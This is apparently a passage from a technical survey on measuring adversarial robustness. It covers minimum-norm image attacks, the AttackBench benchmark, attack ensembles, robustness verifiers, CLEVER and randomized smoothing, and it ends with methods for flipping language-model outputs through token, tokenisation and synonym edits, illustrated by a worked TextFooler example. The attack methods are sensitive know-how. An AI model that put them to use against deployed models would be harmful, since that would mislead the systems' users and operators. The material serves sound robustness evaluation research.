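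The linear classifier shows how c affects the result. Moving a distance t straight towards the boundary lowers the score from 3 to 3 − 5t. While the score is positive, the attack minimises t² + c(3 − 5t), which has its minimum at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, the search stops at 0.25, where the score is still 1.75 and the label hasn't changed. With c = 0.24, it reaches the boundary at 0.6, which is the correct distance. Any larger c also gives 0.6, but only because this classifier is linear and the minimisation is exact. In a neural network, a large c makes the first gradient steps depend mostly on the score and little on the perturbation's size, so the search often ends farther away than necessary.

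Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. This accuracy required a lot of computation. When they compared different versions of g, they tried 20 values of c in each search and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value, for a total of 200,000 steps per search.

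Carlini and Wagner keep each altered pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. This works because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. Image files store only whole steps of 1/255, and rounding to these steps can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the result before they count it as a success, and repair it by changing single pixels if necessary. An evaluator who skips this may report perturbations too small to store in an image file.

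The measured distance also depends on which wrong label the attack targets. Carlini and Wagner targeted every wrong label for each of 1,000 handwritten digits. With their best g, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.94 to the easiest wrong label, 3.47 to a random one and 6.03 to the hardest. Only the first average approximates the minimal perturbation as defined here, because an attacker who just wants an error can choose the closest wrong label.

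### Shrinking and widening the radius

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, avoid the search for c. Their attack, FMN, keeps a current perturbation and a radius, which is the largest size the perturbation may have. It starts with both at zero and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, and its gradient. A negative margin means that the model is wrong.
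2. If the model is still right and the attack has not yet found an error, set the radius to the distance at which the linear formula predicts one.
3. If the model is right but the attack has found an error before, widen the radius by a small percentage.
4. If the model is wrong, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then shrink the radius by a small percentage, and further if necessary so that it doesn't exceed the best size found.
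5. Move the perturbation in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If this takes it outside the radius, bring it back to the nearest allowed point, and cut off any pixel values below 0 or above 1.

The move in step 5 and the percentages in steps 3 and 4 shrink over the run, so the perturbation swings back and forth across the boundary by less and less.

In the one-number example, FMN gets close to the true distance of 1, whereas DeepFool stopped at 1.5. The percentages below are illustrative, and we assume each move is long enough to reach the edge of the radius.

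| Change in radius | Radius | Score there | Model | Smallest error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear estimate | 1.5 | −2.25 | wrong | 1.5 |
| shrink by 30% | 1.05 | −0.20 | wrong | 1.05 |
| shrink by 20% | 0.84 | 0.61 | right | 1.05 |
| widen by 15% | 0.966 | 0.13 | right | 1.05 |
| widen by 10% | 1.063 | −0.25 | wrong | 1.05 |
| shrink by 5% | 1.009 | −0.04 | wrong | 1.009 |

When the input is a single number, the search only has to find how far to move it. When the input is an image, the gradient also changes the direction of the perturbation, so the perturbed image moves along the decision boundary towards a point closer to the original. The search may still stop at a point that is closer to the original than nearby points on the boundary but not the closest overall.

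FMN often came within 10% of its final estimate after 10 to 30 queries. Like the other minimum-norm attacks, it gives the whole robustness curve from a single run, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget.

An attack's settings can matter as much as its design. Pintor and colleagues compared two attacks, FMN and FAB, on a digit classifier trained to resist attacks. With the best settings for each image, the median ℓ1 distance was 2.95 with FMN and 3.08 with FAB. With one setting for all the images, FMN's median rose to 4.18 and FAB's to 225.7. The choice of settings alone therefore made FAB's median 73 times as large for the same model. Under ℓ2, however, an older attack called DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN on another robust digit classifier, with a median of 0.79 against 0.94.

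### Searching with labels alone

All of these attacks need gradients, whereas decision-based attacks need only the label that the model returns. The evaluator starts from an image that the model already labels differently, such as a photograph of something else, and blends it with the original. A binary search over the proportions of the blend then finds where the label changes. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it down to about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

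The point where that line crosses the boundary is rarely the boundary point closest to the original. The attack therefore tries moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. Each query shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, so the search usually takes many more queries than a gradient-based search. The attack is still useful for checking models whose gradients mislead other attacks, a problem known as gradient masking.

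### Summarising the distances

The search gives an evaluator one distance for each image, except where it fails. With no limit on the perturbation's size, every search should succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with any other image that the model labels differently. A failed search therefore provides no evidence of how robust the model is on that image, since it gives no upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation.

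As the ten-image example showed, averaging only the successes can make a weaker attack look stronger. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with the hardest wrong label, their best g succeeded on every image, with an average distance of 6.03. A version that used the network's probabilities instead of its logits had a smaller average distance, 2.93, but that average covers only the 18% of images on which it succeeded.

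A weak attack can normally only make a model look more robust, but leaving its failures out of the average can also make the model look less robust. The attack that failed on the hardest of the ten images averaged 5.6, below the true mean of 7.4, so its average is no longer an upper bound on that mean.

Pintor and colleagues count a failed search as infinity and an image that the model already gets wrong as zero. The median is then the budget at which the attack has fooled the model on half of the images. If an attack finds the exact distances on all but the two hardest of the ten images, the median is still 4, the correct value, but the mean is infinite. Because failures on nearly half of the images can leave the median unchanged, the evaluator has to report the number of failures as well.

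Counting images the model already misclassifies as zero mixes ordinary accuracy with robustness, but leaving them out can reward a model for getting difficult images wrong. For example, a second model might have the same ten distances, except that it also misclassifies the images at 1 and 2 before any attack.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Mean, errors counted as zero | 5.9 | 5.6 |
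| Mean over correct images only | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Median, errors counted as zero | 4 | 4 |
| Median over correct images only | 6 | 8 |

The second model is worse on two images and no better on any other, yet it scores higher on both summaries that cover only correctly classified images. When comparing models, it is safer to count misclassified images as distance zero. A report that gives distances only for correctly classified images needs to state the clean accuracy next to them.

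DeepFool's original summary follows a third convention, which, like the margin curve, measures the distance to any change of label. Images that the network gets wrong therefore still contribute positive distances. CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of the ImageNet test images in that study, so its published average of 0.0027 includes many such distances. That average measures the stability of the network's labels and cannot be compared with one that counts misclassified images as zero.

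Reporting the whole robustness curve avoids most of these choices. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, so existing errors are visible, and it levels off above zero if some searches failed. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual single numbers for hiding this plateau. A success rate at one budget and a median both omit the attack's performance at larger budgets, where a broken attack is easiest to see.

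### Comparing attacks under equal conditions

AttackBench tests the attacks themselves. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public software libraries and the inventors' own code, against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is either a forward pass through the network to compute the scores or a backward pass to compute a gradient. Limiting the number of steps would have been less fair, since some attacks need several passes per step and others restart or adjust their settings as they run.

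The benchmark wraps the model in a counter, so the attacks' code needs no changes. When an attack reaches the limit, the counter returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which stops further progress. It also saves the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, because many implementations return the last one instead of the best. To include fixed-budget attacks, the team ran each at up to ten budgets, doubling or halving the budget until one succeeded and another failed, then narrowing the gap between them.

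To score an attack, the team first built the best curve that all the attacks together could produce. For each image, they took the smallest distance that any attack had found. Scionis and colleagues, who use the same construction, call the result the attack frontier. The score, known as attack optimality, is

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the model's clean accuracy, and ε_min is the smallest budget at which the frontier falls to zero. A is the area under the attack's robustness curve up to ε_min, and A* is the area under the frontier. An attack that never succeeds would leave accuracy at ρ(0), so the area under its curve would be ρ(0) · ε_min. The score is 1 for an attack that matches the frontier and 0 for one that never succeeds within ε_min.

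The formula printed in AttackBench uses the accuracy at ε_min where it should use the clean accuracy, although the accompanying text describes the clean accuracy. Because the frontier's accuracy is zero at ε_min, the formula as printed reduces to A/A* and gives weaker attacks higher scores. Scionis and colleagues print the corrected version. The correct formula includes the clean accuracy because the area under a curve depends on where the curve starts. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) therefore warn, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, against comparing raw areas across models with different clean accuracies.

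On the ten images, the clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε_min is 20, so an attack that never succeeds has an area of 16. The frontier, if it is exact, has an area of 5.9. An attack that finds a perturbation of 14 instead of 7 for one image has an area of 6.6 and scores (16 − 6.6)/(16 − 5.9), or 0.93. An attack that fails completely on the image at 12 scores 0.92, so failures now lower the score. A failure on the image at 20 does not, because the area is measured only up to 20.

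The hardest image also affects all the other scores. If its minimal perturbation were 60 instead of 20, the attack that finds 14 where the minimum is 7 would score 0.98 rather than 0.93, even though its error is the same. An attack may therefore score close to 1 despite sizeable errors on individual images, and a difference of half a point between two attacks may matter more than it seems.

No attack in AttackBench matched the frontier on every model. On CIFAR-10, a different attack had the best average score for each norm: 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞. One library's version of an attack failed on 62% of the images even with no limit on perturbation size.

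Scores could differ just as much between implementations of the same attack. APGD, a gradient attack that is also part of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1 with its inventors' code and 26% with the version in the ART library. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the inventors' code scored lower, with 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97.0% for the version in the AdvLib library. The main difference that Cinà and colleagues found between these two versions was the default loss function.

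The team also reports five programming errors. The examples it describes make an attack crash, for instance when an image's label has a certain value. An evaluator will notice a crash, but an unsuitable default is more dangerous because the attack finishes and returns plausible distances that are much too large. To make a result reproducible, a report therefore needs to state the library and its version, the loss, and the number of restarts and queries, as well as the attack's name.

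### Combining attacks within a query limit

Different attacks do best on different images, so an evaluator can run several and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. This is always valid, because any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the smallest one that exists. The evaluator must also decide how to divide a limited number of queries among the attacks. AttackBench gives every attack the same number, although some stop improving after a few hundred.

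Scionis and colleagues used a simple procedure to select attacks and divide queries among them. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes whichever addition raises the average optimality score most per extra query. An addition can be a new attack, a longer run of one already selected, a restart from a random point, or a run aimed at a particular wrong label. The candidates were seven attacks, including FMN and a version of APGD that the team had adapted to search for minimal perturbations. For ℓ0, the procedure allocated 8,500 of 12,000 queries to the σ-zero attack and 300 to FMN.

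The team built these combinations, or attack ensembles, on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, eight trained on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Each test used 1,000 images. The ensembles came in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The average scores on the two groups of models differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice of attacks was not specific to the models used to make it.

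The team compared the ensembles with AutoAttack once on the whole robustness curve and once only on accuracy under attack at AutoAttack's usual budget. The table shows the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Comparison | Queries per image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve | 4,000 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Whole curve | 12,000 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
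| Usual budget | 4,000 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Usual budget | 12,000 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack is clearest under ℓ2. At the usual budget, the 12,000-query ensemble lowered measured accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and on one ImageNet model it lowered it from 20.3% to 15.5%. Even the smallest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, the most widely studied distance, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual budget, lowering accuracy by 0.2 points more on average.

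The comparison at AutoAttack's usual budget favours AutoAttack, which is designed for one budget at a time. The comparison over the whole curve favours the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets and draw straight lines between the results. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is. The ensembles offer little to an evaluator who needs only the standard ℓ∞ figure, but much more to one who wants the whole curve or a result for ℓ0, where AutoAttack provides no baseline.

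The ensembles also let an evaluator stop early. Suppose an established model has a curve from 12,000 queries, and a new model's curve is already below it everywhere after 4,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, so Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new model at that point, which saves two-thirds of the queries. The decision could still be wrong, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

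The same limitation applies to the optimality score, because the frontier is only the best result from a particular collection of attacks. If every attack in the collection finds a perturbation of size 14 for the image whose true minimum is 7, the frontier has an area of 6.6 instead of 5.9, and an attack that should score 0.93 scores a perfect 1. Adding a better attack to the collection lowers the frontier and, as a result, the scores of the other attacks.

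A large collection of attacks helps only if they fail in different ways. All seven in this one rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the collection cannot faithfully evaluate models whose defences hide or distort gradients. On such a model, the attacks could all find perturbations of similar size that are much larger than the smallest one. Ruling this out requires a certified radius, a distance within which a proof shows that the output does not change.

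## Proving that no smaller perturbation exists

A successful attack puts a ceiling on an image's minimal perturbation, and a certified radius puts a floor under it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the floor as β_L and the ceiling as β_U, so that

β_L ≤ minimal perturbation ≤ β_U.

A lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation is much harder to establish, because the proof has to cover every image within that distance of the original. If an attacker can move each of 3,072 pixel values up or down by as many as 8 steps of 1/255, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images.

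One of the ten images in the running example has a minimal perturbation of 7, but the smallest that a weak attack found was 14. Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, shows that the model is right everywhere within 3.5 of the image. The model is then known to be robust on this image at a budget of 3 and known not to be at 15, but at 8 the image remains undecided. The width of the gap between 3.5 and 14 isn't enough to tell whether the attack or the proof is too weak. Here both are, since a better attack would lower the upper bound to 7 and a better proof would raise the lower bound almost to 7.

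Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and whose certified radius is at least r. If the verifier certifies half the true distance for each of the ten images, certified accuracy at 8/255 is 10%, because only the image with a true distance of 20/255 qualifies. The true accuracy at that radius is 30%, between the certified 10% and the 40% measured under the weak attack.

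### Bounds for piecewise-linear networks

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, u). Each unit either outputs zero (off) or passes its input on unchanged (on). Once we know which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear, and the exact formula for linear classifiers applies. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which can reach 2³⁰⁰ in a network with 300 units, tiny by current standards.

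A network with one input and two units shows how verifiers avoid checking every pattern. Let its score be

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

and let the original input be x = 0. The model is right while the score is positive. The score equals 1.5 − |x|, so the minimal perturbation is 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. For a perturbation budget of ε, both units lie between 0 and ε, so the score is at least 1.5 − 2ε. This proves robustness only for ε below 0.75, half the true distance. The bound is loose because it allows both units to reach ε at once, although only one can be on at a time.

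Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the input. When x is between −ε and ε, ReLU(x) is at most (x + ε)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (ε − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves ε, so the score is at least 1.5 − ε. The certified radius is therefore 1.5, which equals the minimal perturbation. In deeper networks, the linear bounds are somewhat loose at every layer, so the certified radius is usually smaller than the minimal perturbation.

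Both methods are incomplete, so a failed proof is not evidence of an error. A complete verifier adds branch and bound. When a bound is too weak, it picks a unit that could be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases and computes new bounds for each. In the example, splitting at x = 0 leaves one active unit on each side, and even interval bounds then prove the full 1.5. The verifier discards every case it has proved and splits the rest again, until no cases remain or it finds a real error.

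With enough time, this procedure can determine whether an error exists within any given ε, and repeating it with different values of ε narrows down the minimal perturbation. But the number of cases can double with each split. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the minimal perturbation even to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. The paper therefore offers fast, incomplete bounds.

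### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a set of inputs, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 92%. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry, runs a standard attack and then tries incomplete bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so the more complex methods matter mostly for proving robustness.

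The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an ImageNet classifier, and some of those properties let the attacker change only one pixel. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 properties at a budget of just 1/255. That test excludes images that simple bounds could verify, so it contains only harder cases.

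Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved robustness for all 200 of the transformer questions. That may be correct, but the competition was unlikely to catch a mistake, because it accepts such a result unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Verifiers do have bugs, and in the main track the organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one case for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that others could check.

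Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so different software may give different labels to an input very close to the decision boundary. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to exceed the input limits slightly, so both tools could count as correct when one proved a property and the other reported a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules removed this tolerance for inputs.

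### CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it

In 2018, complete verifiers could handle only very small networks. Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER that needs only gradients and works on large ones. It starts from a valid lower bound. If the margin between the correct label and a wrong label can fall by at most L per unit of distance, it can't reach zero before

distance = margin / L.

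Here L is the steepest slope of the margin within a chosen distance R of the image. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every wrong label and takes the smallest result, or R if R is smaller.

In the earlier one-number example, the score is 4 − x² and the input starts at x = 1, where the margin is 3 and the minimal perturbation is 1. Within a distance of 2, the slope is steepest at x = 3, reaching a size of 6. The bound is therefore 3/6 = 0.5, which is valid but loose. Underestimating the steepest slope as 2.5 would give 1.2, which is larger than the true distance of 1.

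CLEVER has to estimate L because nobody can check the slope everywhere. Weng and colleagues computed gradients at 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and kept the largest gradient from each batch. They then fitted a distribution that statisticians use for maxima and took its upper end as L. This estimate can exceed the steepest slope in the sample, but only if the sample contains some evidence of steeper slopes elsewhere.

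Weng and colleagues' own tests show that the CLEVER score can be too high. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack found perturbations smaller than the score for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target label. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the score and the perturbation size differed fairly little in these cases. CLEVER is therefore a useful estimate for those networks, but it isn't a true lower bound, because a true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful perturbation.

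The error can also be arbitrarily large. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, adds a step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network's answers barely change, but its gradient becomes zero almost everywhere. Every slope CLEVER samples is therefore zero, and its score indicates great robustness, though the network is as fragile as before. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with ramps so narrow that random samples almost never land on one.

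*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and that sampling many points will probably include some outside any small region where gradients are misleading. It also extends the method to networks with a rounding step. These answers address known causes of failure, but not Goodfellow's objection that the method gives no warning when it fails. An evaluator who gets a high score therefore can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate is wrong.

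### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it gives a real guarantee with a known probability of error. It does so by changing the classifier. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, describe the most widely used version, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. For each image, the evaluator takes these steps:

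1. Make many copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and run the original network on each copy.
2. Take the most common label as the output. A separate batch of copies determines this label, so that the choice doesn't bias the next step.
3. Count how often the network gives this label, and use the count to compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability under noise. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
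4. If p is above one half, certify the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the network's errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. If the errors cover a share 1 − p of the original cloud, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image that far puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary, so half of the copies are wrong. No other arrangement of the same share of errors allows a shorter move to do this.

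The certificate holds only for the smoothed classifier, which outputs the majority label over noisy copies of the image. The original network may still fail on a tiny perturbation, because a few misclassified points near the image barely affect the majority vote. Getting the guarantee therefore requires deploying the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction. Each certificate can also be false with probability up to α, so with α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, up to ten may be false on average.

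The noise also lowers accuracy. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28, far larger than any radius it can certify in practice. Sun and colleagues report that smoothed networks trained on noisy images had clean accuracies of 81.3% at σ = 0.25, 68.7% at σ = 0.5 and 51.5% at σ = 1. Increasing σ allows larger certified radii, but for fewer images.

The standard formula is also cautious about the other labels. As Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, it treats them as a single rival with probability 1 − p. A formula with separate probabilities for the top two labels is

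(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.10, the standard formula certifies nothing, but the formula that uses both gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5. Using it requires the evaluator to bound several probabilities at once. The usual correction divides α by the number of labels. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, this lowers an α of 0.001 to one in a million per label, which makes every bound looser. Delattre and colleagues get tighter bounds by pooling the unlikely labels.

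### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the evaluator can't conclude that the probability is exactly 1. With N copies that all agree, the lower bound is α^(1/N). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this gives the largest radius that anyone can certify:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on the probability | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
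| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

The model is the same in every row, but an evaluator who uses 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 reports a radius over 50% larger. The extra copies help most on the easiest images. If the true probability is 0.99, the radius can't exceed 1.16 unless the bound is wrong, however many copies the evaluator makes.

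### The case against the average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. It equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, for the same reason that the mean minimal perturbation equals the area under the robustness curve. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of the papers claimed record results with a customised model, and seven of those based the claim on ACR alone.

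Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. If a classifier always outputs "cat", noise never changes its output, so its radius on every picture of a cat is the maximum in the table above. That maximum grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

In practice this takes few copies with two classes but impossibly many with ten. On CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the "cat" classifier would have an ACR of only 1.91/10, or 0.19, while the best trained models reach about 0.76. It would need more than 10⁵² copies per image to match them.

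The dependence on sampling is also a problem with ordinary numbers of samples. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers at σ = 1 on a task with two equally common classes. One always predicts the same class, while the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its smoothed version is always right.

| Copies per input | ACR, always the same answer | ACR, right on 90% of copies |
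|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead.

A more practical objection is that easy inputs dominate the average. At σ = 1, raising an input's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its radius by about 0.7. Raising another input's probability from 0 to 0.76, which turns a wrong answer into a right one, increases the average by about the same amount. Increases that leave an input's probability below 0.5 don't change the average.

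To test whether this had affected research, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that exploits it. They trained a network on noisy images, discarded the hard images, repeated the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that could still cause errors on the easy ones. At σ = 0.5, the method discarded 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The table compares the result with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR, all at σ = 0.5.

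| Training method | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The method that ignores hard images has the highest ACR and the lowest clean accuracy. Its lead over CAT-RS is too small to mean much here, since ACR varied by about 0.001 between training runs. At σ = 1 the lead was clear (0.844 against 0.815). On ImageNet, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the ACR gains that the best earlier methods had made over plain noise.

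The earlier gains are still real. At a radius of 1.75, CAT-RS certifies four times as many images as plain noise, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. Someone who expects large perturbations might reasonably prefer the models with a high ACR. But these models trade accuracy on hard images for larger radii on easy ones, and the average doesn't show this.

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements. When everyone uses the same number of copies and the same α, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the best σ for each. When these settings vary, papers should report the distribution of probabilities over the test set, measured with about 100,000 copies per input. Readers can then work out results for other settings without running the model again. For example, at σ = 1 with only 100 copies and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5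 requires a probability of at least 0.81. The easy-images network reaches this on 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so that is its expected certified accuracy. One model is better than another under all settings only if it has more images above every probability from 0.5 to 1. Often neither model does, so which one is better depends on the settings.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

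For small networks trained with verification in mind, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy can nearly meet. Ladner and colleagues include six such networks, whose training kept interval bounds tight. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column adds the images on which it ran out of time to those it verified, so it gives the highest accuracy that could remain under a perfect attack.

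| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified plus undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
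| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

At 8/255, the true accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network is known to within 1.34 percentage points. At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network has more undecided images and could be more robust.

Models tested with attacks score much higher at the same budget. The CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues had an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about twice the best certified figure in the table. Loose proofs explain very little of this difference, because even a perfect verifier could not raise the standard network above 36.83%. The networks themselves differ, because training one to be easy to verify greatly reduces its accuracy, including on unaltered images (57.19% against 93.68%). A better attack could still lower the 73.71%, but the 35.49% is a proven minimum unless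 the verifier has made a mistake.

Under ℓ2, one model's certified accuracy is sometimes higher than another model's accuracy under attack. At a radius of 3.0, the usual ImageNet budget, the best smoothed classifier in the comparison by Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 20.4%. One of the ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues attacked at that budget had 15.5% accuracy under attack, and a stronger attack could only lower that figure.

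## Finding the smallest edit that flips a language model's output

Searches for image perturbations rely on changing pixel values by tiny amounts, which is impossible with text. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to these embeddings and take a small step, but the resulting point is almost never the embedding of a token.

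Token embeddings are far apart. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the closest two of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, are 0.030 apart in ℓ∞ distance, and that the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. Rounding a perturbed vector to the nearest token usually moves it so far that the perturbation stops working, according to *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025).

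Attackers can still use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. In tests on GPT-2, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does this, then tries each candidate and keeps a replacement only if it raises the loss.

### What counts as a flip

For a text classifier, a flip is a change from the correct label to any other. For a multiple-choice question, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) counts a flip when the model's highest-ranked option changes. Only the question can be edited, so the options and the correct answer stay the same. In some of the paper's examples from a science test, a doubled space or a typo turned a right answer into a wrong one.

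A model's output can flip without any change to the text, which makes the edit distance zero. Most strings can be split into tokens in several ways, and *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes searches for a split that makes a model's answer wrong. This matters only if the attacker can submit tokens directly, since someone typing into a chat window can't choose the split.

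Generated answers need a stricter definition of a flip, because almost any edit changes some of the wording. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compares a small model's answers to school mathematics problems before and after suppressing one word of the question. A judge model found a substantive change in the reasoning in 29.4% of cases, and the final answer changed in 23.0%. The answer went from right to wrong, as a minimal perturbation requires, in only 4.6% of cases, and from wrong to right in 13.5%. If there is no final answer to compare, someone has to judge the whole response.

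### A greedy search on a film review

TextFooler, the synonym attack mentioned earlier, comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients, and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much this lowers the probability of the correct label. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out function words such as "the".
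2. Take up to 50 close synonyms of the top-ranked word. Keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the whole sentence similar enough to the original.
3. Run the model on each remaining version. If any version flips the label, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the synonym that lowers the probability most and move on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if its score is above zero, and gives a score of 1.5 to this 20-word review: "The film starts slowly, but the acting is superb and the quiet ending, set on a beach, is very moving." Deleting "superb" lowers the score by 1.4, deleting "moving" by 1.1 and deleting "quiet" by 0.6. The search tries the words in that order.

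| Word | Best substitute | Score afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | excellent | 1.2 | positive |
| moving | affecting | 0.3 | positive |
| quiet | muted | −0.4 | negative |

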